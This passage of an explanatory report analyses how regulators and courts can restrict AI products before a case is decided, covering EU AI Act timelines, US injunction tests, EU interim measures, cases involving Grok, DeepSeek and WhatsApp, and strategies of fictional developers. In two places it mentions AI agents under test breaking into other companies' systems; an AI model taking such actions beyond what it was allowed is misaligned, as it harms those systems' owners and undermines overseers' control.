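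| The Commission decides a disputed ban | 6 months | 60 days |

The last two limits both run from the day the authority notifies the others of its ban.

Suppose that in 2028 Siskin launches a new version that breaks the rules. An authority becomes suspicious in month 4, evaluates the software, and finds the violation in month 12. Siskin does nothing, and the authority bans the software in its own country in month 13. The other countries have to follow by about month 16 if nobody objects, or month 19 if somebody does and the Commission sides with the authority. Siskin's legal duty to correct the software covers the whole EU from the start, but a company willing to ignore one authority may well ignore that duty too.

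If Siskin replaces the software every six months, the first ban will come too late to matter, as the order against Dunnock did, unless it also covers later versions with the same fault. Siskin could still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules. A faster review by the other countries would help little, because the first 12 months of Siskin's case pass before any of the deadlines start.

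Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Authorities can't use its procedure to enforce the high-risk requirements until those apply in December 2027. Before then, they can use it against prohibited systems and against risky systems that break the transparency rules, as a recital on Springlex explains. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

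The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national regulator, supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own *general-purpose AI model*, the Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks. The Office would therefore usually handle a case about a frontier developer's chatbot.

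## Orders that stop a product before the case is decided

Siskin's software had been on sale for a year before the authority found a breach. A court or regulator can avoid that wait with an interim order, which it issues before deciding whether there was a breach. Stopping sales early also greatly reduces the fine needed to deter a company like Dunnock, the fictional AI developer. But whoever issues the order must act on incomplete evidence and may be wrong.

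A few regulators can issue such orders themselves, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. NHTSA and many other US agencies have to persuade a judge to issue them.

### The four-part test in US courts

The usual tool is a *preliminary injunction*, an interim order that a US court issues after a hearing. In an emergency, a federal judge can first issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days and which the judge can normally extend once.

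The modern federal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over sonar exercises off southern California, which they said harmed whales and other marine mammals. To get a preliminary injunction, a party has to show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
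- the balance of hardships is in its favour
- the order is in the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot repair after the trial. A company that loses some sales can usually claim damages later, but nobody can undo a death or the release of dangerous information.

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required a likelihood, and it lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. The stricter standard could be a serious obstacle for a regulator worried about a frontier model. Suppose the regulator can show a 2% chance that somebody will use the model in a deadly attack before the trial. The harm would be irreparable, but a judge could easily decide that it isn't likely.

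### Whether an agency gets an easier test

Agencies have argued that they should not have to meet all four parts of the traditional test, because Congress has already put them in charge of the subject. The Supreme Court rejected this argument from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US labour regulator, in June 2024. The NLRB wanted a court to make Starbucks reinstate workers it had fired in Memphis during a union campaign, while the agency decided whether the firings were illegal. The appeals court had required only reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that judges must apply the traditional four-part test.

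Justice Thomas wrote that it was hard to imagine how the NLRB could lose under the easier test. The majority presumed that courts will follow the traditional principles unless Congress clearly directs otherwise, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases. It also refused to let judges defer to an agency's preliminary view of the facts or the law. Justice Jackson agreed that the lower court should reconsider the case, but thought that Congress had given clear directions on how courts should handle labour disputes, as SCOTUSblog explains.

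What an agency must show therefore depends on the wording of its statute. Under the FTC Act, a court weighs the equities and considers the FTC's likelihood of success, and the Act doesn't mention irreparable harm. The vehicle safety law simply lets the Attorney General ask a court to prohibit a violation, so NHTSA would probably have to meet all four parts of the usual test for a preliminary injunction.

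California's state courts make it easier for the government to get an order before the case is decided. In December 1980, IT Corporation opened a hazardous waste site in Imperial County. The county believed the site's permit covered only geothermal and pesticide wastes, and sued in February 1981. The planning director found that about two-thirds of the waste over two months had come from other industries.

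In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, set out the test that applies when a law specifically authorises an injunction against a violation. If the government shows a reasonable probability that it will win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Bird reasoned that a legislature that bans an activity and authorises injunctions against it has already decided that the activity does significant public harm.

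The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The judge then compares the actual harms on both sides and considers how certain the outcome is. IT Corporation failed to rebut the presumption because, although it would lose a lot of revenue, it could still accept the wastes its permit covered. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would struggle to rebut the presumption if the order disabled one feature of a model, and would have a better chance if it took the developer's only model offline. The law firm Severson reports that a later California decision applied the presumption to orders that require a defendant to do something, as well as to orders to stop.

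The county still had to wait six months for its order, after nine days of hearings. The case had not gone to trial when Bird ruled in November 1983, 33 months after the county sued.

Meeting California's test doesn't guarantee that an order will take effect. In May 2020 the state sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors. On 10 August a judge ordered the companies to stop. An appeal court suspended the order ten days later and upheld it in October. In November voters passed a measure that let the companies keep using contractors, so the order never changed how they worked.

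### Weighing the two possible mistakes

A judge who has to decide early can make two mistakes: refusing an order to a plaintiff who deserves it, or granting one against a defendant who has done nothing wrong. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed choosing whichever course has the lower expected cost. Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge in Chicago. If P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it, then the judge should grant it only if

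P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Suppose a regulator asks a court to stop sales of an AI model. If the regulator is right, continued sales will cause $2 billion of irreparable harm before the trial. If the regulator is wrong, the order will cost the developer $300 million.

If the regulator has a 30% chance of winning, the expected cost of refusing the order is 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million and the expected cost of granting it is 0.7 × $300 million = $210 million, so the order is granted. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $200 million for refusing and $270 million for granting, so the order is refused. The two costs are equal when the chance is 300 ÷ 2,300, or about 13%.

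So the formula can justify an order against a developer that will probably win its case. That is hard to reconcile with Winter, which came 22 years later and requires the plaintiff to show that it will probably win. Some federal appeals courts still let a strong showing of harm make up for a weaker case. In a stricter court, the regulator with a 30% chance of winning would not get the order.

The harm in the formula has to be irreparable. In the 1986 case, Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, had dropped its distributor, American Hospital Supply. The distributor asked for an emergency order on 18 June 1985, got a temporary one the next day, and got a preliminary injunction on 8 July, 20 days after it asked. Posner upheld the injunction. The distributor's likely loss was irreparable mainly because Hospital Products was insolvent and couldn't have paid damages. The distributor had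 posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the order proved to be a mistake.

An AI start-up that could not pay for the harm its model might do would be in the same position as Hospital Products, so a court would have more reason to stop it. This partly makes up for the weakness of liability against companies with few assets. But federal rules exempt the US government from posting a bond. If a federal agency stopped a model by mistake, the developer would probably get nothing back, so all its lost sales would count toward Hd. Posner also allowed courts to count harm to third parties on either side, which would include harm to users who lose access to the model.

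A regulator can improve its chances by asking for less. Suppose Dunnock's model does $150 million of harm a month, as before, and the regulator wants to keep it off the market for its last five months, which would prevent $750 million of harm. If Dunnock earns $200 million a month from the model, a wrongful order would cost it $1 billion. If the regulator has an even chance of winning the case, the expected harm from refusing the order is $375 million and the expected loss to Dunnock from granting it is $500 million, so the court refuses.

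If the regulator asks only for a one-month pause while Dunnock runs the missing tests and fixes what they reveal, a wrongful order costs Dunnock $200 million. The comparison is then $375 million against $100 million, so the court grants the pause. This assumes that the tests find the problem and that Dunnock can fix it in a month.

### Putting a price on a catastrophe

Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the 1986 case, thought that nobody could ever put a number on P or on either harm, and he noted that the majority had not tried. Posner had called the distributor's harm substantial while admitting that nobody knew the amount with any precision.

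The objection is stronger for frontier AI. If the regulator has a 30% chance of winning and a wrongful order would cost $300 million, the formula favours an order whenever Hp exceeds $700 million. A catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion reaches that threshold if the chance of it happening before the trial is 7 in 100,000. No test of a model can tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, yet the court would refuse an order at the lower risk and grant one at the higher. A regulator could therefore justify stopping almost any model by describing a bad enough disaster.

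Posner presented the formula as a way to organise a judge's thinking, not as a "quantitative straitjacket". A judge who refuses to estimate the harm still has to grant or deny the order, and denying it means treating the expected harm as too small to justify it. A judge who has only a rough idea of the harm can still compare it with the break-even figure. If a model is leaking medical records and plausible estimates of the harm run from $2 billion to $10 billion, the judge doesn't need to know which is right, because they all exceed the break-even figure of $700 million.

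This is a good answer for ordinary harms. For a rare catastrophe, plausible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the result depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Winter favours the developer because it requires the harm to be likely, while California's presumption favours the government if it can show a probable breach. The California approach seems better suited to rare disasters, because a legislature can consider the risk from all models together, while a judge sees one model that will probably do no such harm. However, it depends on the legislature having chosen sensible rules.

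Mistaken orders can do permanent damage too. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Swygert pointed out that it was one of only two companies outside the communist world making surgical staplers, and thought the order might have helped destroy it. Posner accepted that judges should consider the harm of pushing a company into bankruptcy. An order against a start-up's only model could also bankrupt the company.

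### Interim measures in EU competition law

The European Commission can issue an interim order in a competition case without a court's permission. Under Regulation 1/2003, it has to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The company can answer the Commission's objections and have a hearing before the order is issued. It can appeal afterwards, but the order stays in force unless the EU's General Court suspends it. The AI Act gives the Commission a separate interim power over AI models.

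The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the burden of proof as fairly high, which is why the Commission has rarely used the power. A 2001 case probably discouraged it as well. The Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to let rivals use its way of dividing the country into sales areas. The court suspended the order within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order.

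The Commission did not try again for 18 years. On 26 June 2019 it opened a case against the chipmaker Broadcom, and 112 days later, on 16 October, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in its contracts with six makers of television set-top boxes and modems. Broadcom appealed but later offered commitments, and the Commission closed the case in October 2020. According to Steptoe, the decision made clear that the power to issue such orders also covers harm that builds up gradually.

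### Four AI cases

Regulators have used interim restrictions against AI companies, with very different speeds.

In May 2024 the social network X began using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads EU privacy enforcement against X because X's European headquarters is in Dublin. In early August the Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. X made the commitment permanent on 4 September, and the case ended without a ruling.

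X had three months to use the posts before it agreed to stop, and it released a new version of Grok five days later. The agreement did not settle whether a company may keep using a model already trained on such data. The Irish regulator asked the EU's privacy regulators for a joint opinion on the general question, but the opinion, issued in December 2024, left much of it to be decided case by case. The Irish regulator opened a full inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

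Italy's data protection authority acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became very popular in January 2025. On 28 January the authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority banned it from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, though this did not affect people who had already installed it.

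The other two cases concern WhatsApp, which Meta owns. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service. The ban was due to start on 15 January 2026 and would leave Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority began investigating the prominence of Meta AI in WhatsApp in July 2025. In November it widened the case to cover the new terms and began considering an interim order (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). It issued the order on 22 December, suspending the terms only as far as they would have effects in Italy (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*). A Meta spokesperson called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said that chatbots had strained systems not designed for them (Reuters,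 *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). Meta exempted Italian phone numbers when the ban started, but later began charging chatbot companies there for each message.

The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025. The case at first covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, according to a notice republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Commission sent its objections in February 2026. On 4 March, Meta let the rival chatbots back in for a fee. The Commission considered the fee so high that it had the same effect as the ban, so it sent a second set of objections in April. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* dates the hearing to 5 May. Meta also offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to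 Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

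| Case | First formal step | Restriction | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X and Grok, Ireland | Early August 2024, court application | 8 August 2024, agreement | Days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 28 January 2025, questions to the company | 30 January 2025, order | 2 days |
| WhatsApp, Italy | November 2025, interim procedure | 22 December 2025, order | About a month |
| WhatsApp, Commission | 4 December 2025, case opened | 9 June 2026, order | 187 days |

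The privacy regulators could act within days partly because they had less to prove. A competition authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and explain why the harm would be irreparable. Italy's competition authority still issued its order 24 days before the ban was due to start, whereas the Commission issued its order almost five months after that date.

The order reopened WhatsApp to rival AI assistants, but some had already given up on it, and the order could not bring their users back. According to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*, OpenAI told its WhatsApp users in October 2025 to switch to the ChatGPT app, after more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

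Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that waiting for a final decision could have been too late because the market might already have tipped towards Meta. She also said the order imposed little burden, since Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. A regulator that wants a developer to run new safety tests would have no earlier practice to restore.

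Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", arguing that it let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The court had not announced a ruling by early December.

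These cases are only a rough guide to how fast a safety regulator could act, because there are few of them, they include only cases in which the regulator got a restriction, and none was about a model that could physically hurt people. Even so, the range matters for Dunnock. An order that took as long as the Commission's would arrive just after Dunnock had retired its six-month model. The Italian competition order came 68 days after Meta changed its terms. If a regulator stopped Dunnock 68 days after launch, Dunnock's gain would be about $224 million, and the break-even fine would be about $550 million instead of the $1.47 billion it would be without an interim order.

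### What a stop order cannot reach

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian order. Anyone could download them and run the model on their own computers. Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud service on 29 January. The Italian order restricted how DeepSeek handled Italian users' data, so it did not affect copies that other people ran.

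US courts would have the same problem. A federal injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not cover someone who had already downloaded the weights independently. A court could forbid a developer from publishing a model, but the regulator would have to learn of the plan and prepare a case before the release date.

An order also applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction. The two orders required Meta to reopen WhatsApp in Europe but not elsewhere, and a company can usually comply by blocking users in one country. Users can often get around the block with software that hides their location, as many Italians did in 2023 when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after a similar privacy order. A national order also does little to protect a country from people abroad who misuse the model, for instance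 to attack its hospitals' computers. A company with no staff or assets in the country can ignore the order altogether. Meta had too much at stake in Europe to do that, while DeepSeek had much less to lose in Italy.

The law a developer may have broken determines whether an order can restrict what it does with a model internally. Privacy law covers the use of personal data anywhere in a company, so the Irish regulator could restrict the training of Grok. Product safety laws mostly apply to products that are on the market or in use. An order against sales would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins by AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during tests. A developer under a sales ban would lose revenue, but it could still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the ban might not delay its next model.

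An order that stops an AI model may not cover its successor. Federal courts have to describe in reasonable detail what they forbid, which makes it tempting to name only the current model.

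## What a developer can do while an investigation is open

Interim orders are rare, so a developer under investigation usually decides for itself what to do with its product. The investigation doesn't change whether the product is legal, but the developer now knows what the regulator thinks, and that knowledge can make later sales more expensive.

### Keep selling: WHOOP and the FDA

WHOOP, a US company that sells a fitness band by subscription, kept offering a disputed feature while it argued with the FDA. The feature, Blood Pressure Insights, estimates the wearer's blood pressure and launched in May 2025. The FDA raised concerns that month, and in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July it told WHOOP that it was marketing the feature without the clearance or approval a medical device needs.

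WHOOP replied that the feature was for general wellness, which the device rules exempt. It publicly refused to switch the feature off (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 14 August 2025). It also appealed against the letter and lobbied Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary. Weeks before the letter, Kennedy had told Congress that all Americans should use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

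In *WHOOP, There It Is*, a consultant's account of the dispute, Karow (2026) notes that the FDA could have sought a court order to disable the feature. Instead, the agency changed its policy. Under guidance it issued on 6 January 2026, a band can estimate blood pressure with light sensors and still count as a wellness product if the maker doesn't claim "medical-grade" data or insights. WHOOP dropped that kind of claim. On 17 June, the FDA told the company in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified". That was 338 days after the warning letter, and WHOOP had sold the feature throughout.

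However, in November 2025 a customer sued WHOOP on behalf of other buyers, relying on the FDA's warning. Rowe (2025), in *Class Action Complaint*, alleged that every buyer had paid for a product "that could not legally be sold". Karow thinks WHOOP might have ended the dispute sooner if it had changed its wording in May.

Other companies shouldn't expect the same result. WHOOP had a sympathetic Health Secretary and a feature that was unlikely to hurt anyone quickly. Karow had been fairly confident that the lobbying would fail.

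### Expand, change the product or release a successor

A company can also expand during an investigation, as Tesla did with the Cybercab. It gains revenue and customers who will complain if the regulator removes the product. But each unit sold makes a recall more expensive, though it may not increase the fine. Under US vehicle law, the fine for a related series of violations reaches its maximum at 5,000 vehicles. An AI developer can withdraw a model from a million users almost as easily as from a thousand, so expanding adds little to the cost of a recall, but it increases the number of people the model might harm.

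A developer can change its product, which stops new breaches without losing all the sales. In Minnesota, where a ban on AI that makes nude images of real people took effect on 1 August 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, told a court that it would suspend features for local users. Grok had already changed there by the time the court ruled on the ban in September, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). A fix does not cancel earlier breaches, but federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use it as proof that the earlier product was defective, so a company has less reason to fear that a fix will be treated as an admission.

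An AI developer usually changes a product by releasing the next model. The developer keeps its revenue, and any later order to withdraw the old model costs it little. The new model also breaks the rules if the developer hasn't fixed the problem, and the second hard case below depends on whether it has.

### Withdraw, pause or use the model internally

Withdrawing a product is the safest choice legally, but it is expensive if the product has a short life. Dunnock, the fictional AI developer, would give up a sixth of its model's extra profit by pausing for one month.

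Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, three days after launching them. The US government had ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to them, but a start-up with only one model would have lost all its sales.

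A developer can also stop selling a model but keep using it internally. As under a sales ban, the developer loses the revenue but can still use the model to help build its next one, and the public may still be at risk.

### Settle, seek an exemption or contest jurisdiction

A company that settles or offers binding commitments gets a predictable result and often avoids a finding against it. The main drawback is that an FTC order usually binds the company for 20 years. Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012 without a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the terms. If Dunnock accepted a 20-year order covering its testing practices, the order would apply to about 40 generations of models, so it would have an effect even though Dunnock retires each model before a case about it ends.

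An exemption lets a company sell a product that doesn't meet a rule, usually with conditions. Zoox had to accept a production limit and went four years without charging fares. Exemptions are available only where the law provides for them, and applying for one makes it harder for a company to argue later that the rule never covered its product.

Contesting jurisdiction means arguing that the regulator has no authority over the company or the product. WHOOP took this position on its blood pressure feature and lost little. DeepSeek made a similar argument to Italy's privacy regulator, which banned its data processing anyway. Refusing to answer on these grounds is risky because it gives the regulator less reason to wait for the company's cooperation.

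### Sue to block the law: xAI in Colorado and Minnesota

A developer can also ask a court to stop a state from enforcing the law at all. xAI tried this in two states in 2026, with very different results.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, making six constitutional claims and arguing that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on racial justice. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Colorado's attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation.

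xAI had not won an argument about the law, because the state had agreed to the bar. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists a joint request from the two sides. xAI had not yet asked for a preliminary injunction either. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) refers to a "forthcoming motion", and the reasons Chung gave were that xAI did not object, that the pause would save everyone the cost of litigation, and that it was in the public interest.

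The terms bar the attorney general from acting on any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. The bar also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and its wording doesn't limit it to xAI. Read literally, it gives every developer permanent protection for violations during that period, even if xAI eventually loses.

Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower version, which the governor signed on 14 May and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give their business customers documentation, and those businesses must notify consumers and let them ask for human review of adverse decisions. According to the National Law Review, the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the anti-discrimination duties that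 xAI had challenged.

xAI has to request its injunction within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The docket showed no request by mid-November. If the state finishes the rules on 1 January, the deadline will be 29 January. A court that took 37 days to decide, as one did in Minnesota, would rule on 7 March, and violations up to 21 March would be safe from enforcement.

The lawsuit probably did less to change the law than the order of events suggests. xAI (2026) said in its own complaint that the governor and attorney general had asked legislators in May 2025 to delay the old law. A state working group published its proposal for a replacement on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The attorney general also said in the joint request that the state did not intend to enforce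 the law until it had finished the rules, so xAI mainly turned that intention into a court order.

In Minnesota, the state fought back:

| | Colorado | Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State enacted the law | May 2024 | 7 May 2026 |
| xAI sued | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Law due to take effect | 30 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| State's response | Agreed to wait | Opposed any delay |
| Result | Enforcement barred on 27 April | Injunction refused on 4 September |

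Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after Minnesota enacted the law. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". Frank did not decide whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day. In February, a federal appeals court had accepted that an unexplained 16-month delay justified refusing an injunction against another Minnesota law, on deepfakes (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A developer that waits for an investigation before challenging a law may therefore be too late to get the law suspended.

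### Duties that begin with an investigation

Whichever option the developer chooses, it has to deal honestly with the regulator. It may object to a subpoena or ask for more time, but it can't ignore one.

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit or an investigation, it must stop deleting relevant records. In the US, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. For an AI developer, relevant records may include test results, staff messages, user conversations and old versions of a model. Keeping them can conflict with privacy promises. In a 2025 copyright case, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. A lawsuit can also lead to a separate dispute over records. In a private lawsuit, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of documents and asked the judge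 to stop it.

Misleading a regulator can do a company more harm than the original problem. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's regulator thought Cruise had misrepresented the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

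A company must not punish employees who report problems to the authorities. US securities rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission. In May 2026 Connecticut passed a law that includes protections for whistleblowers who work on frontier models.

Publicly traded US companies must disclose important legal proceedings to investors, but an investigation alone does not always count as one. They still can't describe a risk as hypothetical if they know it has happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of its users' data that way. Private companies that raise money can't mislead investors either.

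### How selling after notice raises the penalty

Many laws count each day, each customer or each sale as a separate violation, so the possible fine grows while the company keeps selling, but it has to grow quickly to change what the company does. Dunnock gains $100 million a month and expects each dollar of fine to cost it 41 cents, so the fine must grow by about $244 million a month, or $8 million a day, to make stopping worthwhile.

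How violations are counted matters more than the size of each fine. The FTC can seek about $53,000 a day for a continuing breach of one of its orders, which Dunnock would hardly notice. Colorado's new law allows up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If the state counts each affected consumer separately, about 12,200 consumers a month would be enough to matter to Dunnock. Minnesota can fine a company $500,000 per violation while xAI's lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), so about 490 violations a month would have the same effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Fines for even a tiny share of them in Minnesota could have exceeded what the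 feature earned, and xAI switched features off there.

Notice also makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. In US vehicle law, for example, the reasonable-care defence is much weaker for cars sold after NHTSA has described the fault to the maker. The FTC can seek civil penalties for breaches of its rules only if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was prohibited.

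Until 2030, Colorado must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that a company loses this right if the violation was knowing or repeated.

### What a regulator's silence protects

A regulator's silence generally isn't approval, and a regulator that does nothing for a year can still act in the second. Even a public promise of leniency may not help much. Colorado's attorney general announced that enforcement of the state's new rules on automated decision-making would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind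 later enforcement decisions, and the Chamber wanted the policy written into the rules.

Other people can sue even if the regulator doesn't act. The FDA's closeout letter didn't bind the customers suing WHOOP. In 2019 a federal judge struck down the FDA's lenient deadline for e-cigarette applications after health groups sued.

A regulator's silence counts as permission under a notify-and-wait system, but the permission may not be final. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued to undo the purchase in 2020. A judge ruled for the company in 2025.

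Silence can still help a company in two ways. The US government normally has five years to seek a civil fine, so a long enough delay ends the risk of a fine for old sales. A company can also argue that it had no fair warning. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court threw out a fine because the company could not reasonably have known how the Environmental Protection Agency read its own rule. This argument protects sales made before the agency explained its view, but probably not later ones.

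A written decision is more useful than silence, but companies have to check what it covers. The FDA told WHOOP that its letter did not cover other products or further changes to the feature.

### A developer that honestly believes the rule does not apply

In 2027, a fictional company called Siskin sells software for screening job applicants in California and Colorado. The software ranks applicants, and then a manager who understands the scores reads every application and can overrule the ranking. Siskin therefore believes that neither state's rules apply.

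Siskin is probably right about California and wrong about Colorado. California's rules cover software that replaces human decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and a manager like this one takes Siskin outside them. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a decision, if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Suppose Siskin's customers use the software to reject 5,000 Colorado applicants a year, compliance costs $2 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that the state will fine Siskin the maximum. The expected fine is 0.3 × 5,000 × $20,000 = $30 million, so Siskin should comply even though it thinks it will probably win. But with the right to fix violations, Siskin may pay no fine if it corrects the problem within 60 days of a letter, so it can wait for the letter at little risk.

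That works only if Siskin's belief is honest. If its lawyers had warned it that the law probably applied, the state could treat the violation as knowing and refuse it the 60 days. Siskin's best protection is an analysis written before the launch that deals with the arguments against its view. Once the state explains its reading in a letter, Siskin can comply while it challenges that reading in court. If it keeps selling its product unchanged, its claim of good faith will weaken each month.

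### A replacement that ships before the finding

In month 4, Dunnock receives its first letter, about the safety tests it skipped. It replaces the model in month 6, and the finding comes in month 24.

Retiring the old model stops new violations but does not undo past ones. Dunnock also has to keep the model's weights and test records, because the model may be the main evidence. A developer might normally delete an old model to save storage, but deleting this one could be a crime if the aim was to obstruct the case.

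If Dunnock tests the new model properly, its risk is limited to the first six months. If it skips the tests again, it has released a second noncompliant model, this time after receiving the regulator's letter. By month 24 it could have released three more models this way, and the regulator would not need to examine each one closely, because skipping the tests is itself the breach. Dunnock would earn the extra profit for the whole two years, but it would have a much harder time persuading a judge that the first breach was a mistake.

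Dunnock must also be careful about what it tells the regulator. In month 6, it could truthfully say, "We have withdrawn the model." But that could be a false statement if the regulator had asked whether Dunnock still releases untested models.

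## Frontier AI in the United States: state investigations and lawsuits

OpenAI had two disputes over California law in 2026 that resemble Dunnock's case. In February, a watchdog group accused it of violating SB 53, a new state law on frontier models, by releasing a model without safeguards that its own safety policy required. In November, the state sued it, mainly under much older laws, because AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

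### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

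Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the main duties. A large developer must:

- publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model
- send the California Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally
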